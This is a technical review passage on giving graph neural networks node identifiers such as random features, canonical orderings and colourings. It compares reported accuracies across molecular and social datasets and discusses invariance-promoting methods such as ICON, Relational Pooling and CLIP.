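Pellizzoni and colleagues compared several kinds of identifier on four datasets with two classes each. NCI1 has 4,110 molecules, labelled by whether they slow the growth of a lung cancer cell line. Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules, some of which cause mutations. IMDB-b has 1,000 networks of actors who appeared in the same films, and COLLAB-b has 5,000 networks of researchers who worked together. The actors and researchers have no features.

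The table gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The networks have five layers except in the last column. The weak Tinhofer ordering numbers nodes only within groups that look alike. The Laplacian encoding gives each node coordinates computed from a matrix that describes the edges.

| Identifiers | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | IMDB-b | COLLAB-b | COLLAB-b, two layers |
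|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 / 83.8 | 100 / 83.0 | 75.4 / 71.8 | 57.2 / 56.1 | 75.3 / 75.3 |
| Arbitrary ordering | 100 / 67.8 | 100 / 70.9 | 98.4 / 65.4 | 70.6 / 67.5 | 93.2 / 75.1 |
| Random values | 100 / 67.1 | 100 / 73.1 | 100 / 62.4 | 58.0 / 56.8 | 91.7 / 72.1 |
| Tinhofer | 99.9 / 71.5 | 100 / 74.9 | 89.1 / 70.0 | 66.8 / 64.8 | 94.7 / 75.2 |
| Weak Tinhofer | 99.9 / 81.9 | 100 / 82.6 | 89.1 / 67.8 | 93.1 / 79.5 | 93.0 / 80.8 |
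| Laplacian encoding | 99.9 / 77.3 | 100 / 76.2 | 89.1 / 68.0 | 96.2 / 74.6 | 95.7 / 75.8 |

On NCI1, random values lowered test accuracy by almost 17 points and an arbitrary ordering lowered it by 16, while the weak Tinhofer ordering lowered it by only 2. The plain network already fitted 99.9% of the training molecules, so it didn't need identifiers to tell them apart. Colour refinement separates all the different graphs in these datasets, within three rounds for the molecules and one round for the social networks, so neither NCI1 nor Mutagenicity contains a pair like decalin and bicyclopentyl.

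On IMDB-b, identifiers greatly raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy. All three schemes that compute identifiers from the graph reached 89.1% on the training data, whereas random values reached 100%, probably because the dataset contains identical graphs with different labels. Only arbitrary identifiers can tell two such graphs apart, and memorising them does not help classify a new graph. The test results are noisy, though, with a standard deviation of 9 points for random values.

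On COLLAB-b, an arbitrary ordering raises the five-layer network from 56.1% to 67.5%, but the plain five-layer network had hardly learned anything. The plain two-layer network scores 75.3%, and an arbitrary ordering makes no difference to it. Only the weak Tinhofer ordering is clearly better than the best plain network, by about 5 points. Pellizzoni and colleagues suggest that plain networks have trouble finding good weights when the nodes have no features, so any additional information helps. For this reason, other researchers often give each node its number of neighbours as a feature.

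Two details of the experiment affect how far these losses apply elsewhere. Training ran for 1,000 epochs, and the reported accuracy comes from the epoch with the highest training accuracy. Pellizzoni and colleagues chose this rule to measure the worst-case gap, and they note that in practice one should choose the epoch using separate validation data. An earlier epoch might have shown a smaller loss of accuracy. According to the appendix, 90% of the graphs went into the test set, which would leave 411 NCI1 molecules for training. This may be a slip, since the paper's pattern-finding experiment used 90% for training.

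### The gap follows the covering number

Identifiers push similar graphs apart, which raises the covering number, the number of points needed to have one close to every graph. Pellizzoni and colleagues report that the covering number correlates strongly with the generalisation gap, and this holds for most of the table. Across the table's six rows, the correlation between points per graph and the gap is 0.93 on NCI1, 0.97 on Mutagenicity and 0.94 on IMDB-b.

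On COLLAB-b, however, the correlation is −0.17 for the five-layer networks, compared with 0.90 for the two-layer networks. Several of the five-layer networks could not fit their training data, and a network that does badly on both training and test data has a small gap between the two.

The covering number is useful for ranking identifier schemes on one dataset, but not for ranking datasets. The plain two-layer network has a covering number of 0.214 per graph on COLLAB-b and no generalisation gap, while on NCI1 its covering number is only 0.090 per graph and its gap is 18 points. The estimates also require so much computation that they come from a single run, so they are rough.

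### How often does the answer change?

A lower test score doesn't prove that the output depends on the identifiers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured this dependence directly with the invariance ratio. For an example $x$, it is the share of random assignments that produce the most common answer:

$$r(x) = \max_i \Pr[f(x) = i].$$

If a network predicts "no" for a molecule under 7,900 of 10,000 identifier assignments and "yes" under the rest, the ratio is 0.79. The ratio is at most 1 and, with two possible predictions, at least 0.5. A dataset's ratio is the average over its examples.

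They trained three architectures with 64 random numbers per node on four real datasets, and redrew the numbers throughout training. After each of the 500 epochs, they took up to 1,000 examples and ran the network on each with 10,000 new assignments of random numbers. Redrawing the numbers did not make the networks invariant to them. In most cases the ratio started high and fell during training. The pattern was the same with eight random numbers per node, and with a weaker penalty on large weights.

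Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that the networks learn to use the identifiers, but in a way that depends on their values. The fall in the ratio during training is weak evidence for this on its own. An untrained network may give every example the same answer, which makes its ratio 1. Once its answers vary, random values can change them in borderline cases, even if the network is no more sensitive to those values than before. The final ratios are more informative. For TransformerConv, an architecture with attention, the ratios on test data were 0.76 for a dataset of possible HIV drugs, 0.70 for a citation network and 0.53 for a dataset on whether molecules enter the brain.

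Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the same paper. A single pass can't be right more often than the most common answer appears. On the citation network, the ratio is 0.70 and the accuracy is 70.6%, so the most common answer would have to be correct for nearly every article. A majority vote over many passes would then be almost perfectly accurate, but the same architecture reached only 76.1% with the ICON penalty. The ratios and accuracies may come from different epochs or settings, so the finding that the answers often change is safer to rely on than the exact values.

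A high ratio isn't always a good sign either. In the 2024 version of their work, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured the ratio for a network that was no better at identifying nodes in triangles with random features than with a constant feature. Its answers were almost completely invariant because it had learned to ignore the identifiers.

### Random features against no identifiers

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also compared test scores on six datasets. Five come from the Open Graph Benchmark, a standard collection with fixed training and test sets. Three tasks are to predict whether a molecule blocks HIV replication (ogbg-molhiv), binds to an enzyme associated with Alzheimer's disease (ogbg-molbace) or enters the brain (ogbg-molbbbp). The other three are to predict the subject of an article (ogbn-arxiv), the class of a web page (Squirrel) and which researchers will collaborate in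 the future (ogbl-collab).

The table shows the results for GraphConv, the message-passing architecture of Morris and colleagues. The last column is the average change for five architectures with eight random numbers per node.

| Dataset | Size | No identifiers | 64 random numbers | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbg-molhiv | 41,127 molecules | 70.3 | 56.4 | −9.8 |
| ogbg-molbace | 1,513 molecules | 62.6 | 52.3 | −8.4 |
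| ogbg-molbbbp | 2,039 molecules | 63.4 | 59.1 | −4.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 articles | 72.1 | 71.3 | −4.7 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 pages | 32.4 | 28.9 | −3.2 |
| ogbl-collab | 235,868 authors | 46.2 | 40.1 | −3.9 |

The molecular scores are areas under the ROC curve, in per cent, so random guessing would score about 50. The scores for articles and pages are accuracies. For collaborations, the score is Hits@50, the share of true links that the network ranks above the 50th-highest-ranked false link.

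Each score is an average over only three random seeds, so small differences mean little. On ogbg-molhiv, for example, GIN, the sum-based network of Xu and colleagues, lost 1 point with 64 random numbers, which is within the noise. But GraphConv lost 14 points there, with standard deviations of about 2.5. With eight random numbers, the average score fell in all 30 combinations of dataset and architecture, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

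The baselines on ogbg-molhiv are weak. The five plain architectures scored between 70.1 and 72.8, while Wang and Zhang list a published score of 77.1 for GIN and got 78.3 with their own network without noise. On ogbl-collab, the baselines scored between 43.9 and 47.1, close to the 44.8 that Wang and Zhang list for a graph convolutional network. Part of the gap on ogbg-molhiv may come from standard additions such as a virtual node, which exchanges messages with all the other nodes. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) reports that adding one matched or improved GIN's results on nine of ten other molecular datasets.

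Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also searched a fairly narrow range of settings, three or five layers of width 32 or 64, while Wang and Zhang searched between two and ten layers and widths up to 128. A wider search might have raised the baseline on ogbg-molhiv, but it might also have found settings in which random features do less harm.

### Small gains and a few large ones

Sato and colleagues tested the same kind of random features as in their triangle experiments on three biological datasets and found no harm. MUTAG and NCI1 contain molecules, and PROTEINS contains proteins that the network classifies as enzymes or non-enzymes. The table shows the area under the ROC curve.

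| Network | MUTAG | NCI1 | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.806 |
| GIN with random features | 0.949 | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.890 | 0.819 | 0.804 |
| The same with random features | 0.904 | 0.816 | 0.812 |

Five of the six scores rose. All the gains were small, though two were statistically significant at the 5% level: GIN on NCI1 and the graph convolutional network on PROTEINS. Sato and colleagues followed earlier work on the same data in choosing the number of epochs, up to 350, by cross-validation and reporting cross-validation scores. Choosing the best epoch this way tends to inflate scores slightly. It can also slightly favour networks whose scores vary more between epochs, and random features add variation.

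GIN's gain on NCI1 is unlikely to come from greater expressive power, because colour refinement separates all the molecules in that dataset within three rounds and GIN can match colour refinement. If the gain is real, the random values may have acted as noise that made memorising the training data harder.

Wang and Zhang tested a wider range of tasks, and their results vary far more.

| Dataset | Score | Without noise | With noise |
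|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, subject of an article | accuracy | 87.4% | 20.1% |
| PubMed, subject of an article | accuracy | 89.5% | 69.3% |
| Squirrel, class of a page | accuracy | 52.0% | 38.3% |
| ogbl-collab, collaborations | Hits@50 | 62.8% | 7.4% |
| ogbl-ppa, links between proteins | Hits@100 | 5.6% | 39.9% |
| em-user, class of a group of nodes | F1 score | 0.641 | 0.896 |
| ogbg-molhiv, HIV replication | ROC area | 78.3% | 77.7% |
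| ZINC, 12,000 molecules | mean error | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| ZINC, 249,456 molecules | mean error | 0.046 | 0.051 |

The two columns also differ in architecture. The network with noise is an ordinary message-passing network, while the one without noise is Wang and Zhang's own, more elaborate architecture with all the random inputs set to zero. Some of each difference between the columns may therefore come from the architecture rather than the noise.

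Identifiers may help on ogbl-ppa because they let the network tell a shared partner from two partners that look alike, which a plain network can't do, and two proteins with many partners in common are more likely to interact. The baseline of 5.6% is unusually low, since Wang and Zhang list 18.7% for a graph convolutional network, but the 39.9% reached with identifiers is far above that too. The same reasoning should apply to ogbl-collab, yet noise severely hurt performance there, so identifiers don't always help in practice on tasks where they could.

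The em-user result rests on little data. The dataset has 324 labelled groups of nodes, and a tenth of them, about 32, form the test set. The improvement amounts to roughly eight of these test groups.

Noise made little difference on the molecular datasets. However, *Graph Positional Encoding via Random Feature Propagation* (2023) found that on the smaller ZINC dataset and ogbg-molhiv, random values worked significantly better when propagated repeatedly along the edges than when used raw.

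### The same data, different losses

Four datasets each appear in two of these papers, and the two papers' results disagree on all four. The table shows the change in score, in points, from adding random features to the nodes.

| Dataset | Milder result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | +0.6 (Sato and colleagues, GIN) | −16.7 (Pellizzoni and colleagues) |
| ogbg-molhiv | −0.5 (Wang and Zhang) | −1 to −18 (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) |
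| Squirrel | −3 to −4 (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) | −13.7 (Wang and Zhang) |
| ogbl-collab | −2 to −6 (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) | −55.5 (Wang and Zhang) |

The harm therefore depends on more than the dataset. On NCI1, the two experiments differ in at least four ways besides the measure of success. Sato and colleagues redrew the random values on every pass, used a single number per node, applied dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and chose the epoch by cross-validation. Pellizzoni and colleagues chose the epoch that fitted the training data best, and they don't mention dropout or redrawing in their description of the set-up. Each of these differences would tend to increase the harm in the second experiment, but no one has tested them separately on this dataset.

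Redrawing the random values probably explains part of the difference. It helped every network without attention in the PATTERN experiments of Puny and colleagues, described earlier. But redrawing isn't enough by itself, since Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did it and still found losses on all six datasets. The number of random values per node seems to matter less, at least above eight. GraphConv scored 55.9 on ogbg-molhiv with eight per node and 56.4 with 64.

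### Which explanations fit?

It is easier to explain why identifiers rarely help than why they hurt. In the four datasets of Pellizzoni and colleagues, colour refinement already separates all the graphs, so identifiers can help tell graphs apart only in networks that are weaker than colour refinement. Sato and colleagues similarly explain their small gains by saying that the numbers of neighbours already distinguish most nodes in real graphs. In the citation network ogbn-arxiv, each article has 128 numbers derived from the words of its title and abstract. Two articles will rarely have the same numbers, so these features already act as identifiers.

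A network could give the random values zero weight and do as well as before, so none of this explains a loss. Extra inputs alone don't cause the loss either. *Open Graph Benchmark* reports that GIN with a virtual node did as well or better with additional chemical features on nine of ten molecular datasets. Unlike random values, those features carry information about the molecule.

Small training sets might also cause the harm, but the evidence for this is weak. Among the three molecular datasets of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, the largest had the biggest average loss. ZINC allows a closer comparison because it has the same task at two dataset sizes. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, noise raised the error by 0.005 with both 12,000 and 249,456 molecules. The increase at 12,000 molecules is within the variation between runs, so size could still have a modest effect, but the results don't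 suggest that more data removes the harm.

The NCI1 column in the first table is the best-controlled evidence on why identifiers lower test accuracy. Its networks had the same architecture and training procedure and differed only in their identifiers, and all fitted the training data almost perfectly. Test accuracy was 67.8% with an arbitrary ordering, 71.5% with an ordering computed from the graph and 81.9% with the weak version, which leaves most of a molecule's nodes unchanged and so keeps similar molecules similar. This suggests that identifiers do most harm when they make similar graphs look different.

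## Can training teach the network to ignore the identifier values?

Identifiers would do no harm if the network gave the same answer for a graph under every assignment. A network can do this, as the earlier example of counting identifiers within two steps shows, but ordinary training rarely produces one that does. Researchers have tried averaging the output over many assignments, changing the assignment throughout training, and penalising the network when two assignments give different outputs.

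### Averaging over every ordering

Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations*, start from any network $f$ that receives numbered graphs and average its output over all $n!$ orderings of the nodes:

$$\bar f(G) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} f(A, X, I_\pi).$$

Here $I_\pi$ gives the nodes the one-hot identifiers 1 to $n$ in the order $\pi$. Renumbering the graph only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the average is exactly invariant. It is also universal on graphs of bounded size whose features come from a finite set, if $f$ can approximate every function of a numbered graph. Such an $f$ can approximate any invariant function, and averaging an invariant function leaves it unchanged. The earlier limits on continuous networks don't apply, because the identifiers are always the same distance apart.

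Whether the average distinguishes two graphs depends on $f$. Suppose $f$ outputs 1 if nodes 1 and 6 share an edge and 0 otherwise. In both the hexagon and the two triangles, six of the 15 pairs of nodes share an edge, so the average is 0.4 for both graphs. If $f$ instead outputs 1 only when every pair among nodes 1, 2 and 3 shares an edge, the average is 0.1 for the two triangles, where two of the 20 possible triples meet this condition, and 0 for the hexagon, where none do.

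The obstacle is the number of passes. A graph of 10 nodes needs 3,628,800 passes, which take about an hour at one millisecond each. At the same speed, a graph of 20 nodes would take about 77 million years.

Murphy and colleagues reduce the number of orderings by permuting labels only among nodes with the same features. In formic acid, CH₂O₂, this leaves $1! \times 2! \times 2! = 4$ orderings out of 120. They also propose applying $f$ to only $k$ nodes at a time, which leaves $n!/(n-k)!$ terms, or 6,840 for 20 nodes and $k = 3$. Setting $k = 3$ is enough for the rule about nodes 1, 2 and 3, but they prove that every increase in $k$ adds functions that a smaller $k$ cannot express. On Tox21, a dataset of toxic and harmless molecules, the area under the ROC curve was 0.687 with ten atoms at a time, 0.755 with 20, and 0.794 for the same network on whole molecules. Training with ten atoms was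 only 25% faster. Jegelka describes a local variant that averages over orderings of each node's surroundings and then combines the results.

### One random ordering per step

The practical version of Relational Pooling draws one random ordering for each graph at every training step. The output is then right on average, in the sense that its expected value is $\bar f(G)$. But the expected loss of a single output is not the loss of the average output, so training minimises a different quantity. As described earlier, the expected squared error has two parts. With $y$ as the correct answer,

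$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where the expectation and the variance are over orderings. The original method minimises only the first term on the right, while the sampled method minimises both.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 for the triangles and 0 for the hexagon. Multiplying the rule about nodes 1, 2 and 3 by ten makes its average correct for both graphs, so the original loss is zero. But on a single random ordering of the triangles, the scaled rule gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the sampled loss on that graph is $0.1 \times 81 + 0.9 \times 1 = 9$. A network that counts the identifiers within two steps can be right under every ordering, which makes both losses zero. Sampling therefore favours networks that don't depend on the ordering. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the sampled loss is an upper bound on the original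 one.

Murphy and colleagues tested the sampled version on circular skip link graphs with 41 nodes. The network had to recognise which of ten skip lengths a graph had. The dataset contained 15 renumbered copies of each graph, and each round used 12 for training and three for validation. Every network was trained for 1,000 epochs, with a new ordering in each, and averaged five orderings for each prediction.

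| Network | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN without identifiers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GIN with sampled orderings | 37.6% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

The second row is well above chance, so the identifiers helped, but it is still a poor result for a task that only requires recognising renumbered copies of ten known graphs. Murphy and colleagues numbered the nodes from 0 to 9 repeatedly, instead of giving each node a unique identifier, because this made learning easier. Even so, each graph has about $10^{33}$ different versions, and training used at most 12,000 of them.

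For molecules, they added sampled identifiers to a message-passing network designed for chemistry and averaged each prediction over 20 orderings. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.812 to 0.832 on a dataset of possible HIV drugs, with standard deviations of about 0.014 over 20 random splits. On two other datasets, the scores changed by 0.005 or less. These results are much better than most results for random features on molecules. The averaging may have helped, and so may using the identifiers only to distinguish atoms of the same element.

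### Redrawing as data augmentation

Redrawing random features at every training step works the same way, but with random values instead of random orderings. It is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of examples while keeping their labels the same. For instance, image classifiers are often trained on shifted or mirrored photographs.

With unlimited training, this would be enough to make the network invariant on the training graphs. By the formula above, replacing a network with its average over assignments removes the variance and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. So if the class of networks includes that average, the network with the lowest loss gives the same output under every assignment. But this guarantee doesn't extend to new graphs. For example, the earlier ReLU unit that responds to identifiers only at nodes with five neighbours doesn't increase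 the loss on training molecules without such nodes.

Real training is far from this limit. For a ten-node graph without symmetries, it would take about 57 million epochs on average for every ordering to appear at least once, while typical training runs last a few hundred epochs.

A network can be checked without trying every assignment. If it gives the right answer for a graph under 500 fresh assignments, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong under fewer than 0.6% of all assignments, however many there are. Training such a network is harder, because each step compares the output under one assignment with the label and never compares two assignments of the same graph. Training therefore discourages dependence on the identifiers only through a small average effect on the weights, among much larger random fluctuations, and a step that improves the answer under one assignment can make it worse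 under others. Redrawing the identifiers was enough for high accuracy on EXP, but on real datasets the networks' answers still often changed with the assignment.

### Averaging when making predictions

A trained network that still depends on the identifiers can make several passes over a graph and average the results. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average of $m$ passes is further than $t$ from the true mean:

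$$\Pr\big(|\text{average} - \bar f(G)| \geq t\big) \leq 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

For $t = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, this requires about 740 passes, whatever the size of the graph. Halving $t$ requires four times as many. About 2,400 passes per graph are enough for the same guarantee to hold for 4,000 test graphs at once.

The inequality guarantees only that the average is within 0.61 of the mean for the five passes that Murphy and colleagues used on the circular graphs, and within 0.30 for the 20 passes they used on molecules. These bounds cover the worst case, in which individual outputs vary between 0 and 1. If the outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the average of 20 passes is usually within about 0.04 of the mean.

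Averaging over more passes brings the result closer to $\bar f(G)$, which is not necessarily the correct answer. The rule about nodes 1 and 6 has a mean of 0.4 for both the hexagon and the triangles, so averaging cannot distinguish them, however many passes are used. Majority voting can even lower accuracy. If a network classifies a graph correctly under 70% of assignments, a vote over 21 passes is right about 97% of the time, but if it is correct under only 30%, the vote is right less than 3% of the time.

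### Comparing two assignments directly

The ICON method of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues adds the comparison that redrawing lacks. For each training graph, it works as follows:

1. Draw random identifiers $R_1$, add them to the node features, and run the network up to its last message-passing layer. Call the resulting vectors $H_1$.
2. Compute a prediction from $H_1$, and from that the usual task loss.
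3. Draw new identifiers $R_2$ for the same graph, and run the same network again to get $H_2$.
4. Add the squared difference between the two sets of vectors to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \|H_1 - H_2\|_2^2.$$

5. Adjust the weights to lower this total, taking both passes into account.

ICON's expected penalty is twice the variance of the last-layer vectors over identifier assignments. With squared error, redrawing the identifiers already penalises the variance of the output. But ICON also acts on examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, where a task loss such as cross-entropy has almost no gradient, and it doesn't need labels.

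ICON leaves the earlier layers unconstrained because, by the theorems above, a network whose layers are all invariant gains nothing from identifiers. In the triangle test, for example, only the final yes or no is the same for every assignment of identifiers. For tasks such as choosing a dominating set, even the last layer has to depend on the identifiers to break ties, so the penalty would discourage what the task requires.

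The penalty measures the distance between vectors, not whether the answer changes. Dividing all the last-layer vectors by ten and multiplying the classifier's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also use weight decay, which discourages large weights and so limits this rescaling.

Training takes two to three times as long, since each step needs two forward and two backward passes. After training, a prediction takes a single pass and requires no more computation than with ordinary random features.

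### Results on real data

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested ICON with five architectures on the six datasets from the previous section. With 64 random numbers per node, ICON scored higher than ordinary random features in all 30 comparisons. By their count, it also beat the same architecture without identifiers in 23 of the 30. The count can't be higher than that, because ICON's average in their table is lower in at least seven.

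With eight random numbers per node, ICON again beat random features in all 30 comparisons, and it beat the networks without identifiers in 22. The table shows the average change in score, in points, relative to the networks without identifiers.

| Dataset | Random features | ICON | Architectures that gained with ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbg-molhiv | −9.8 | +1.5 | 3 of 5 |
| ogbg-molbace | −8.4 | +0.9 | 3 of 5 |
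| ogbg-molbbbp | −4.1 | +1.3 | 3 of 5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | −4.7 | +1.3 | 4 of 5 |
| Squirrel | −3.2 | +1.7 | 4 of 5 |
| ogbl-collab | −3.9 | +1.3 | 5 of 5 |

On average, ICON scored 7.0 points higher than random features but only 1.3 points higher than using no identifiers. The difference, about 5.7 points, makes up for the harm that random features did.

That gain is less certain than the first comparison because each score comes from three seeds. The two averages differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations in only six of the 22 gains and in none of the eight losses. If ICON made no difference and the comparisons were independent, 22 or more gains would occur less than 1% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share datasets and architectures, but a small real benefit is still likely. Even with ICON, these networks are not especially good. Their best score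 on ogbg-molhiv was 76.3, while Wang and Zhang list 77.1 for a GIN without identifiers.

The penalty made the networks more invariant. For three architectures on four of the datasets, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report invariance ratios on test data that average 0.69 with random features and 0.87 with ICON. But the effect varied by architecture and dataset. GIN reached 1.00 on ogbn-arxiv and ogbg-molhiv, while GAT, which uses attention, rose only from 0.56 to 0.60 on ogbg-molbbbp. On that dataset's training data, GraphConv's ratio fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52.

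### Does the network still use the identifiers?

A network can also become invariant by ignoring its identifiers, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note. If it gives them zero weight, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are equal and the penalty is zero. High invariance ratios alone therefore can't show that ICON teaches a network to use identifiers well.

The triangle task is more informative because identifiers should help there. The networks were trained on graphs grown with two edges per new node. The table gives their accuracy on new graphs of the same kind and on graphs grown with three edges per new node, which have more triangles and more neighbours per node.

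| Network | Node features | Two edges | Three edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | Constant | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| GraphConv | Random | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| GraphConv | Random, with ICON | 88.5% | 78.2% |
| GIN | Constant | 76.1% | 56.3% |
| GIN | Random | 72.2% | 55.0% |
| GIN | Random, with ICON | 91.0% | 71.2% |
| GAT | Constant | 75.0% | 56.1% |
| GAT | Random | 71.2% | 58.9% |
| GAT | Random, with ICON | 89.7% | 79.3% |

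With ICON, the invariance ratios were 0.99 or 1.00, and accuracy was 13 to 25 points higher than with a constant feature. The networks could not plausibly have gained this much by ignoring the identifiers, so they must have used them. But they did not learn the exact triangle test, which would work equally well on both kinds of graph. On graphs with three edges per new node, they misclassified roughly a quarter of the nodes, and almost always made the same errors under every identifier assignment.

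EXP gives even clearer evidence, because a network that ignores its identifiers can't score above 50% on it. With ICON, GraphConv reached almost 100%. It also needed fewer epochs than with redrawing alone, but each epoch took more computation, so training time fell by less than the number of epochs did. In the 2024 version of their work, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues used the same kind of penalty under the name SIRI and also found faster convergence and better results on unfamiliar graphs.

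These tasks differ from the real datasets in how much ignoring the identifiers raises the task loss. On EXP, a network that ignores them has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per graph. Using them lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by more than it increases the penalty. On a dataset where a plain network can already fit the labels, using them reduces the task loss little or not at all, so ignoring them is the easiest way to lower the total.

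On the real dataset ogbg-molhiv, with 64 random numbers per node, GIN had an invariance ratio of 1.00 with ICON and scored 72.0, compared with 72.1 without identifiers. On ogbn-arxiv its ratio was also 1.00, but its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.2%. That network may have found a use for the identifiers that doesn't depend on their values. Alternatively, the noise and the penalty may have reduced overfitting early in training, before the network learned to ignore the identifiers. To test this, one could give every node the same identifier in the trained network and see whether its accuracy falls.

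## Can better-chosen identifiers or symmetric processing lower the cost?

Training can only encourage a network to ignore how its identifiers were assigned, so some researchers have changed the identifiers or the architecture. If the graph largely determines its identifiers, the network has few numbered versions of each graph to learn. The choice of assignment also matters less when the architecture treats many assignments alike.

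### Numbering only nodes that look alike

Dasoulas, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring graph neural networks for node disambiguation*, number only nodes with identical features. Their method, CLIP, divides the nodes into groups with the same features and gives the nodes within each group different colours in random order. This allows as many colourings as the grouped version of Relational Pooling has orderings. But where Relational Pooling averages, CLIP takes the largest value of each entry:

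$$x_G = \psi\Big(\max_{c}\ \sum_{v} x_v^{c}\Big).$$

Here $x_v^c$ is the final vector of node $v$ under colouring $c$, and $\psi$ is a small neural network.

The maximum over colourings can differ between two graphs even when the average is the same. Suppose that a node outputs 1 if it and its two neighbours have colours 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and 0 otherwise. The outputs add up to 3 under 10% of the colourings of the two triangles, to 1 under 30% of the colourings of the hexagon, and to 0 under the rest. The average is therefore 0.3 for both graphs, while the maximum is 3 for the triangles and 1 for the hexagon. With 16 random colourings of the triangles, the chance that at least one gives a total of 3 is about 81%.

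If CLIP uses every colouring, it is exactly invariant and is universal on graphs up to a fixed size, even with numerical features and a single round of message passing. Using every colouring is practical only if few nodes share the same features, since the ten carbon atoms of decalin have 3,628,800 colourings. If CLIP samples $k$ colourings instead, its output is random and it takes $k$ times as long to run as a plain network.

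The table shows accuracy on four artificial tasks. A graph is bipartite if its nodes can form two groups with edges only between the groups. Guessing gives 10% on the circular skip link graphs and about 50% on the other tasks.

| Method | Connected? | Bipartite? | Triangle-free? | Circular graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 55.2% | 53.1% | 50.7% | 10.0% |
| Relational Pooling, 1 ordering | 66.1% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
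| Relational Pooling, 16 orderings | 83.3% | 64.9% | 65.7% | 37.6% |
| CLIP, 1 colouring | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
| CLIP, 16 colourings | 99.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With a single colouring, the maximum and the average are the same, so CLIP's lead on the circular graphs in that case must come from other differences between the networks. The maximum more likely explains the results on triangle-free graphs, where going from one sample to 16 added 31 points for CLIP but less than 3 for Relational Pooling. One colouring that exposes a triangle is enough to show that the graph contains one.

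Adding colours raised the same network's accuracy by between 0 and 3.9 points on five real datasets. The largest gain was on MUTAG, which has few molecules, and even that was smaller than the standard deviation across test folds. Random features, by contrast, often cause large losses in accuracy.

### Marking one node and refining

Features alone may leave large groups of identical nodes. Programs that test whether two graphs are the same also use the edges, through a procedure called individualisation-refinement. They run colour refinement, mark one node in a group that still shares a colour, refine again, and repeat until every node has its own colour. *A systematic approach to random data augmentation on graph neural networks* (2021) uses this procedure to generate node features. The possible choices of node to mark form a tree, and a random walk from its root to a leaf gives a sequence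 of marked nodes. The network receives these marks as features and carries out the refinement by message passing.

Marking a node of the hexagon and then one of its neighbours gives all six nodes different colours. There are $6 \times 2 = 12$ ways to choose these two nodes, and the hexagon has 12 symmetries, so every choice gives the same numbered graph. The two triangles also give a single numbered graph, because there are 72 ways to place four marks and 72 symmetries. Individualisation-refinement therefore reduces the number of different inputs for these two graphs from 70, under arbitrary numbering, to two.

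The Tinhofer algorithm, which Pellizzoni and colleagues use, is a simple version of this procedure:

1. Run colour refinement until it stops.
2. If all nodes have different colours, number them in the order of their colours.
3. Otherwise, take the first colour that several nodes share, give one of these nodes a new colour, and return to step 1.

The whole procedure takes time proportional to $(n + m)\log n$ for $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. The resulting ordering is canonical for every graph that colour refinement can identify, and for some others, including the hexagon.

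It isn't canonical if the nodes in step 3 have the same colour but different structural roles. In a graph made of a triangle and a separate four-node ring, all seven nodes start with the same colour. Marking a triangle node produces a different numbered graph from marking a ring node, so the algorithm can produce two versions, far fewer than the 105 that arbitrary numberings allow.

On harder graphs, the arbitrary choices can prevent the network from generalising. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (Soeteman and ten Cate, 2025) tested Tinhofer orderings on strongly regular graphs. In these graphs, all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours two nodes share depends only on whether they are joined. Each of four datasets had 30 renumbered copies of ten such graphs. The orderings separated all the nodes, but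 the network did not generalise to new copies of the same ten graphs.

*Graph Representation Learning with Individualization and Refinement* (2022) proposes a learned version that approximates the search used by isomorphism programs to keep the computation feasible. According to Soeteman and ten Cate, the method loses exact invariance because of these approximations.

### The weak ordering on a small molecule

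Even a canonical ordering can make similar graphs look different. Leaving out the hydrogens, propan-2-ol has a central carbon atom joined to two outer carbons and an oxygen. Replacing the oxygen with bromine gives 2-bromopropane. Suppose nodes are numbered by colour, with the colours in alphabetical order of the elements and outer carbons before central ones. The carbons are then numbered 1 to 3 in propan-2-ol but 2 to 4 in 2-bromopropane, because bromine comes before carbon and oxygen comes after it. The weak Tinhofer ordering of Pellizzoni and colleagues numbers only nodes that still share a colour after refinement, which in both molecules are the two outer carbons.

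| Atom | Full, propan-2-ol | Full, 2-bromopropane | Weak, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer carbon | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other outer carbon | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Central carbon | 3 | 4 | none |
| Oxygen or bromine | 4 | 1 | none |

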